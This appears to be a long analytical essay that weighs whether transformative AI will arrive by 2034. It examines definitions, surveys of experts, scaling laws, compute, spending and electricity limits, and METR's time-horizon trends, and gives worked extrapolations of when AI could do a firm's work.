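# Transformative AI by 2034: The Case For, the Case Against, and What Would Change the Estimate

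## What counts as transformative AI and what must happen by 2034

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) gave the term roughly this meaning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. AI companies, economists and professional forecasters have since predicted when transformative AI, or something like it, will arrive, with dates ranging from a few years away to the next century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but a surprisingly large part arises because people are dating different events.

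The forecast is that by the end of 2034 AI systems will be able to do most of the work of an ordinary firm, and that the economy will change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution as a result. Someone can accept the first claim but reject the second.

### Some vocabulary

Most current forecasts concern large language models, which are programs that take in text and other data and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Training sets the very large collection of adjustable numbers that make up a model. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the developer's software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then usually train the model further on problems with checkable answers, adjusting the numbers to make whatever led to correct answers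 more likely. Inference means running the finished model. Unlike training, which the developer pays for once per model, inference costs money every time the model is used, and that cost determines whether the model is cheaper than a person doing the same work.

Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better methods. If a developer uses four times as many FLOP as last year, and improved algorithms need only a third as many operations to reach any given result, effective compute has grown twelvefold. Forecasters like compute because they can count it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, explains in a guide to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast that Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck, which let her turn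 a vague question about transformative AI into a more concrete one about FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks to compare models over time. A high score is only indirect evidence about anything beyond those problems.

### Rival definitions

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its consequences and left open what sort of system would cause them. *Transformative AI* (plex, Yaakov T and Worley), an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, contrasts this with terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which describe what a system can do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that these capability terms focus most of the concern on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. Under Karnofsky's definition, a narrow system would also count if it changed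 the economy enough.

If transformative AI is defined by its consequences, nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies. The world economy grew by a much larger factor between 1940 and 2020 than in the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution, and computers contributed to that growth, so someone could argue that transformative software is already here. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, plainly meant something bigger. *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* stresses the extreme size of the change and distinguishes it from looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

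In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra described her target as systems "capable of causing a 10 X acceleration in economic growth". World output grows by roughly 3% a year and so doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in under three. Because Cotra's definition requires only that a system be capable of causing this acceleration, a system could meet it in a laboratory, before any firm had bought the system and while growth was still 3%.

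A hypothetical insurer that covers homes and cars and employs a thousand people can show how much the capability terms differ. Most of its employees work at desks, where they read claims, answer customers, set prices, write software and investigate suspected fraud. Some climb onto storm-damaged roofs, and a few appear in court or sign the accounts.

The research group AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", including tasks such as inspecting a roof. Its companion term, full automation of labor, is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, including that of roof inspector. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, uses HLMI for a less demanding standard,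 a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

AGI has no agreed definition, and each forecast supplies its own. One of the most demanding comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which runs the panel, asked about a commercially available system that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, across all sectors, measured against how well people performed in 2025. Its inference may cost at most five times the equivalent human labor. The definition excludes the insurer's roof inspector but includes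 its actuaries and fraud investigators, as well as tax lawyers, architects and editors. A system that falls short in even one desk occupation does not qualify. The cost condition is lenient, since a machine that costs five times as much as a clerk would replace few clerks.

Automating most of a firm's work means that AI does most of the tasks a typical firm's staff now do, at competitive cost and quality. This standard requires a narrower range of tasks but is stricter about cost. An insurer could meet it while still employing its roof inspectors, its courtroom lawyers and the actuary who signs off the reserves.

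### Could, does, and shows

People arguing about 2034 tend to conflate three dates. The capability date is when systems could do the work at competitive cost and quality. The adoption date is when firms have them do it. The output date is when national statistics show the result. At the insurer, these dates might differ as follows.

| Work at the insurer | Capability date | Adoption date | Output date |
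|---|---|---|---|
| Reading claims, checking cover, drafting letters | A system matches a trained clerk at a lower cost per claim | Managers connect it to the claims database and stop having clerks redo each file | Insurers across the country settle more claims per hour of staff time |
| Pricing policies, investigating suspected fraud | A system pursues a case for weeks and notices what is missing from it | The risk committee and the regulator accept its decisions | Fraud losses fall, and premiums with them |
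| Inspecting a damaged roof | A drone or robot does the job, or customers' photographs suffice | The insurer buys the machines or changes its claims procedure | Inspectors move to other paid work |
| Arguing in court, signing the accounts | A system produces the argument or the figures | The law lets a machine answer for them | Little changes until the law does |

AI looks close to being able to do the paperwork. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, Mertens and colleagues expect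 success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. However, "success" here means minimally sufficient quality, and the tasks were chosen because a language model could attempt them. At 88%, about one file in eight would still fall below that minimum, and an insurer would have to check the files to find the failures.

Firms can become more productive without raising national output, which people often overlook. If the insurer settles the same claims with 300 people instead of 1,000, its output per worker has more than tripled, but the country produces no more than before. National output rises when the other 700 produce something else, or when insurance becomes so cheap that people buy more of it. It also takes a few years of data to distinguish a lasting change in the growth rate from a boom. For output statistics to show a transformation by the end of 2034, firms would probably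 have to adopt AI on a large scale by about 2032, and the capability would have to exist before then.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about which of these dates people disagree on. It surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work, while only one US worker in 20 thought so about their own job. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was similarly strong. This suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about how that would affect the labor market. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each person answered about their own job, and jobs at an AI company are not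 typical.

### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts' surveys are close to an experiment on definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It asked 1,714 of them when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI) and 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation (full automation of labor). Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

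The combined answers gave "every task" a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and "every occupation" a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The same survey therefore implies a probability by the end of 2034 of between 10% and 50% for the "every task" wording and below 10% for the "every occupation" wording.

This is odd because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation on the same day. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the "every task" question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the "every occupation" question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about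 real jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Others may have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations, but this fits poorly with the occupations they named as likely to be last, which were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77).

The gap is smaller in a newer round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, a difference of 56 years. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented among the 1,580 respondents, who answered before the events of 2025 and 2026.

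Even the form of the question affects the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and did the reverse with the other half. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. In a similarly odd result from Sacher and colleagues, 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expected it to do four-fifths of their own job.

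A single panel's forecasts can also differ depending on whether transformative AI is defined by its consequences or its capabilities. LEAP's experts gave, on average, a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would rank with that of agriculture, and another 11% chance that it would rank higher, with the rise of humans. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050. The comparison is loose because it mixes averages and medians, but some experts apparently expect a revolution from systems that would fail the panel's AGI test.

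None of these questions covers most of an ordinary firm's work. Machines that could do every task could do most of the insurer's, so the capability date for the firm cannot be later than the date for HLMI and may be much earlier. No similar argument limits how late the output date could be.

### The chain to 2034

Six things must happen for today's AI companies to bring about an industrial revolution by 2034. People who expect it early disagree with people who expect it late about each of them.

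1. More inputs: on the early view companies keep multiplying compute and research effort into the 2030s, while on the late view electricity, chips, data or investors' money run short around 2030.
2. Better models: on the early view models go on completing longer and harder tasks at the recent pace, while on the late view progress slows or turns out to be confined to what benchmarks can score.
3. Faster AI research: on the early view AI takes over enough of the work of improving AI to compress years of progress into months, while on the late view researchers still wait for scarce chips to run their experiments.
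4. Whole jobs: on the early view a system that reliably completes week-long tasks can soon hold down a job, while on the late view jobs depend on unwritten knowledge, rare cases and responsibility that no list of tasks captures.
5. Adoption: on the early view AI slots into a firm much as a remote employee does and competition forces the pace, while on the late view firms need decades to reorganize around it.
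6. Growth: on the early view output accelerates toward Cotra's tenfold once machines do most work, while on the late view the remaining human steps hold it back, and even the fastest scenarios in the expert survey that Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports lift growth only to levels not seen since World War II.

Some links are more necessary than others. Faster AI research is strictly optional, since ordinary progress might produce AI that can do the insurer's work by 2034, though many early forecasts rely heavily on it. Whole jobs, adoption and growth are much harder to do without if "transformative" is used in Karnofsky's sense. Estimating the six probabilities separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because success at one link raises the odds at the next. For example, a system good enough to investigate fraud unsupervised would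 also be easier for the insurer to adopt.

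## How long compute, spending and algorithms can keep growing, and what could interrupt them

An early date for transformative AI depends first on companies continuing to multiply what they put into it. They have some reason to expect a return, because performance has so far risen with effective compute in a regular way. When researchers plot a language model's error at predicting the next word against the compute that went into training it, the points lie close to a curve:

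L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is effective compute and L is the error. L₀ is the part of the error that no amount of compute would remove, and researchers fit the constants A and α to the data. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the removable error that remained.

Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) attributes the companies' rush to expand training to "consistent and predictable improvements from scaling." The law describes prediction error rather than skill at a task such as settling insurance claims, but benchmark scores have tended to rise as prediction error has fallen.

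Each step of AI progress requires about ten times as much input as the one before. A company that adds a million chips every year will therefore see its progress slow, even though its stock of chips keeps growing. Steady progress requires inputs to grow exponentially, which no physical input can do for long.

### Three ways to spend compute

The next-word training is usually called pretraining. Its cost is spread across everyone who later uses the model, so a billion-dollar run costs ten dollars per user if a hundred million people use it.

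Reinforcement learning trains a model further on problems with checkable answers, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. Each operation improves the model less than in pretraining, because the model may write thousands of words and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right.

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to respond to a request. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or try ten solutions and pick the best.

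Epoch AI has estimated that AI's demand for power splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A developer that runs short of text for pretraining can move money to reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so a shortage of one input need not stop progress. However, the cost per request of inference-time compute does not fall as more people use it.

### How fast the inputs are growing

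Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest run on its list is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the record rose 25-fold in a little over two years, or about fourfold a year. Companies now disclose so little that outsiders cannot tell whether the runs of 2026 kept to this trend and must rely on other measures.

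One measure of growth is the total compute a company has. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly, tripling in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, equivalent to growing 3.3-fold a year.

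Growth in the supply of compute shows some signs of slowing. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch also sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips arrives in volume.

The money comes largely from the hyperscalers, the few firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that own most of the big data centers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year.

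Revenue has grown faster than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fourfold in 2025, then rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. These are run rates, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. The total also mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

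Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain input. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* uses a common estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance threefold each year. Other estimates of the yearly reduction are about sixfold, or anywhere from 16-fold to 60-fold. They differ partly because the result depends on the level of performance at which researchers measure it, and on whether they count better training data as an algorithmic improvement. Epoch AI finds a similarly wide range for prices, with the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

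### Where growth could stop

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, is still the usual starting point. It examined whether power, chips, data or delays inside the computers would prevent training compute from growing fourfold a year to the end of the decade, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. According to The Decoder, that would be 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and the biggest obstacles are power and chip production. Grok 4 was on course for this, since fourfold annual growth from its training compute in mid-2025 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations late in 2029.

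Feasible meant technically feasible, and the figures from 2026 suggest that money will bind before physics does.

The leading AI companies' compute can grow faster than the chip industry for a while if they take a larger share of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

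After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For the industry to grow fourfold a year, capital spending would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032. Total world investment is currently about a quarter of output. Unless AI has sped up the whole economy by then, fourfold growth cannot last into the early 2030s.

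Spending growth could end sooner if investors lose patience. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the firms would have to fund any further increase from savings, debt or new shares.

AI companies have so far found lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Of that debt, $34.5 billion went on chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected portion. The article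 concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the deal supports that conclusion.

Some of the risk now falls on Broadcom and Google, which guarantee Anthropic's payments and also earn money when Anthropic expands. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, plus $26 billion in a private sale. The buyers in the private sale included Nvidia, Broadcom, Google, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. A fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic and its guarantors in the same quarter.

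Demand therefore has to keep up, and the latest figures are mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second. The company swung from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million, and it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, eleven times its annual run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. Even at the slower rate, though, revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year.

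By a rough calculation, if the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year from August 2026 and AI capital spending grew 70% a year from $1 trillion, revenue would catch up with spending in about 2030. Investors would have to cover the gap for those four years. Other AI firms' sales would shorten the wait somewhat, and the cost of running the data centers would lengthen it. You and Bye calculate that AI revenue would be as large as today's world economy after tripling every year for about six years. They offer this to illustrate the growth rate, not as a forecast.

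**Electricity.** In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported the 9 GW figure along with a warning that power might be the constraint. The largest known site in Epoch AI's findings, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW, so reaching 9 GW would take about three doublings. The $200 billion estimate now looks low, because Epoch AI puts the upfront cost of a 1 GW data center at $38 billion, and nine would cost $342 billion. The two estimates may not cover the same equipment, though.

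Developers have found ways around slow grid connections. For Anthropic's program, five developers are building a total of 1.43 GW in separate projects, each on a site that already had access to power. Spreading capacity across sites works well for inference, which can run anywhere. A single training run is harder to spread out because its chips must keep exchanging results.

OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW and its power use keeps growing 2.5 times a year, OpenAI alone would draw about 190 GW at the end of 2030, roughly two-fifths of the electricity the United States now uses on average. No grid expands that fast, so a shortage of power would halt the trend around then even if money did not run out.

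Chip factories are still raising output quickly, but not fast enough to meet demand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate that the total computing power Broadcom shipped in the chips it makes for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Yet the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute it had to rent at short notice.

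Memory is the tighter part of the supply. To produce each word, a chip must fetch the model's numbers from memory, so memory often determines how many copies of a model a data center can run. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, made up 63% of their component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. A memory shortage would limit how many AI agents could run, but Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could still support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

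The internet holds a finite amount of good text. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage, because a model can attempt a million mathematics problems and developers can train its successor on the correct solutions. This helps more in some fields than in others, because software can check a proof or a program, but nobody can easily check whether an insurer was wise to fight a claim in court.

The delay problem, which Epoch AI calls the "latency wall", arises because each training step has to wait for the one before. More chips can make a step larger but cannot remove the time signals take to pass through the model and between machines. Epoch AI took this constraint into account and still judged a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible, so on its analysis this limit matters mostly after 2030.

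*AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, reached a similar conclusion. It projects that every input it examines will keep growing exponentially to 2030, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most likely causes of a break from this trend. Nothing in 2026 has contradicted this projection, but it ends in 2030, and most of the limits seem to fall between then and 2034.

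### Are the gains getting too expensive?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, objects on different grounds, arguing that companies have been getting less and less progress for what they spend. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes his essays, which argue that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining or inference, that most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using far more compute each time a model runs, and that the cost of the tasks AI agents complete may be growing even faster than the length of those tasks.

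If he is right, a chart of what the best models can do overstates what a firm can afford to have them do. A test that ignores cost will keep showing progress as long as developers spend more on each attempt. Ord said he would not be surprised if this happened to the measurements of METR, an organization that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, Ord forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He acknowledged that some gains from pretraining remained and that a batch of new compute was coming. His forecast is therefore compatible with rapid progress in 2026, but rapid progress in 2027 would count against it.

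The best reply is that inference quickly gets cheaper. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports that Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI used results from a difficult mathematics benchmark to argue that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Suppose that investigating a suspicious claim costs the insurer $5,000 in staff time, and the first model able to do it needs $50,000 of inference. At Denain's rates, the model would be as cheap as the staff in 12 to 17 months. The problem Ord raises would then delay adoption by a year or two but not prevent it.

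Customers' behavior also counts against the idea that AI costs too much to use. By August, they were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $9 billion a month. Anthropic does not seem to be selling inference at a ruinous loss. Its third-quarter margin was 15%, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, and might have been higher without the short-term compute. OpenAI looks weaker. TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* describes a second-quarter loss that grew faster than revenue, and price cuts after corporate customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese models.

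Cheaper inference does not answer Ord's further point that reinforcement learning improves only abilities whose results software can verify. If the insurer's fraud investigators need other abilities, scaling may never get the model to $50,000 in the first place.

### What a slowdown would do to the forecast

Suppose that from the end of 2026 training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and by the end of 2034 it has grown by a factor of 12⁸, or about 430 million. Each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, so it is more useful to express this growth as about 8.6 tenfold increases.

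If investment stops growing as a share of the economy at the end of 2028, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* assumes that better hardware would still multiply compute by about 1.4 each year. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate as before, effective compute then grows 4.2 times a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. According to the post, that is enough for "continued immense growth in capabilities".

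It might not be enough if algorithmic progress slows too. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and companies cannot keep multiplying the number of researchers. The last row of the table assumes that algorithmic progress falls to 1.5 times a year, a figure used only for illustration.

| Yearly growth after 2028 | Total growth by end of 2034 | Tenfold steps | Share of steps taken by end of 2028 | Equivalent years at today's pace |
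|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4x, algorithms 3x | 430 million | 8.6 | 25% | 8.0 |
| Compute 1.4x, algorithms 3x | 790,000 | 5.9 | 37% | 5.5 |
| Compute 1.4x, algorithms 1.5x | 12,000 | 4.1 | 53% | 3.8 |

This is why many forecasters put so much weight on the next few years. Nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI requires. A forecaster who thinks each tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that achieves it should give each year a probability proportional to how much of a tenfold increase, or how many, it covers. If growth is steady, each year from 2027 to 2034 gets an eighth of the total. If hardware growth slows after 2028, 2027 and 2028 get 18% each and each later year gets 11%. If algorithmic progress slows as well, 2027 and 2028 get 26% each and each later year gets 8%.

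A slowdown in hardware alone has a weaker effect than people sometimes suggest, since nearly two-thirds of the probability still falls after 2028. The popular claim that AI will either transform the world by about 2030 or take decades also depends on algorithmic progress slowing, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence about spending and electrical power.

The middle row is also rather pessimistic about hardware. If the stock of computing power tripled in 2028 and spending on chips then stayed flat, buyers would still add almost as much computing power in 2029 as they already owned, because the same money buys better chips. The stock would grow by a factor of about 1.9 in 2029 and 1.7 in 2030, and this annual growth factor would fall only slowly toward 1.4. It would drop to 1.4 immediately only if spending fell.

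Higher estimates of algorithmic progress change this picture less than one might expect, because they don't change how much models have actually improved in recent years. If algorithms have been improving 16-fold a year, effective compute has been growing far faster than twelvefold a year, so each tenfold increase must have improved models less. A hardware slowdown would, however, delay progress less if algorithms improve faster. By 2034 it would have set progress back about two and a half years if algorithms improve threefold a year, two years at sixfold and one and a half at 16-fold.

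### Slowing down on purpose

People could also interrupt the trend deliberately, and some of those leading it have begun to call for this. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). On the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, he wrote that the company would pace its own training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

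The promise appears sincere, but keeping it will be expensive. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and has committed many times that to its suppliers. A long pause would leave it paying for idle chips while competitors took its customers. This is presumably why Amodei addressed his call to the whole industry.

The interruptions of 2026 were much smaller. A pause in training at one company delays that company by at most the length of the pause, and delays the field less, since rivals keep training and new chips keep arriving. Shelving the public release of a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, delays customers' access and the revenue from it, but the developer can still learn from the model. Frequent interruptions would matter mainly by reducing revenue, which would make investors less willing to fund new data centers.

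Governments could cause a larger interruption. The US government could require approval before a big training run, or ration the power and permits that data centers need. It could also make it easier to build faster. A conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would interrupt supply even if no one had decided to slow AI down.

The estimates below give the rough size of each interruption in years of progress. They assume that growth returns to fourfold for compute and threefold for algorithms once the interruption ends.

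| Interruption | Effect while it lasts | Delay to the field |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops training for a month | Rivals and chip deliveries continue | Under a month |
| Investors hold spending flat for two years | Compute grows 1.4x a year | About 10 months |
| No new AI chips arrive for two years | Existing chips keep working | About 13 months |
| All the leading companies slow down together, as Amodei proposes | Set by agreement | One to two years |
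| Governments freeze the size of training runs for four years | Algorithms still improve 3x a year | About 27 months |

Most of these estimated delays are probably too long for interruptions that leave chip factories running. During a freeze on training, for example, chips would accumulate, and developers could use them all when it ended. The estimated delay from a chip shortage could be too short, because researchers with less compute for experiments would find fewer algorithmic improvements.

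No single interruption in the table would rule out transformative AI by 2034 if it would otherwise arrive in 2030. A two-year delay matters far more to someone who expects the capability in 2032, because pushing it to 2034 would leave no time for firms to adopt it or for the effects to show up in output statistics.

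## What the trends in AI performance imply about dates

Many forecasters extrapolate AI performance because growth in compute alone does not show when AI will be able to do a firm's work. Steve Newman's Second Thoughts essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this. Models master a test soon after it appears, researchers write a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable.

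METR got around the problem by grading each task on how long a skilled person needs to do it. It introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the longer tasks, a person or model must write software that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies, and catches duplicates.

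METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then has the model attempt each task six times and looks for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

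p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

A model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, can be much longer than its 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same fraction, these figures put that fraction at about a third.

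A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also differs among tasks of the same length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

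### The series so far

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
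| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from the table METR (2026) published in January with an enlarged set of tasks. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the range for an early version of Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR originally estimated that horizons double about every seven months, and its January figures still give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Measured from 2023, the doubling time falls to 131 days, and measured from 2024, to 89. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025.

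Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models made most of the easier gain between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, so any trend line that includes those months would overstate the pace of progress.

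Fithian's flat region cannot explain the later growth, though, because all of it lies above that region. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from one hour to more than five in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. A reasonable figure for the doubling time is four months recently and seven months over the long run.

### Carrying the line forward

Forecasters often use a work-year, about 2,000 hours, as a proxy for a whole job. The table starts from Mythos Preview in April 2026, which had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours.

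| Starting value | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 7.0 | 28 months: August 2028 | 49 months: May 2030 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 9.3 | 37 months: May 2029 | 65 months: September 2031 |

Every date falls before the end of 2034. The calculation that uses the 80% starting value would give a later date only if the doubling time averaged more than 11 months, which is longer than in any trend METR has fitted.

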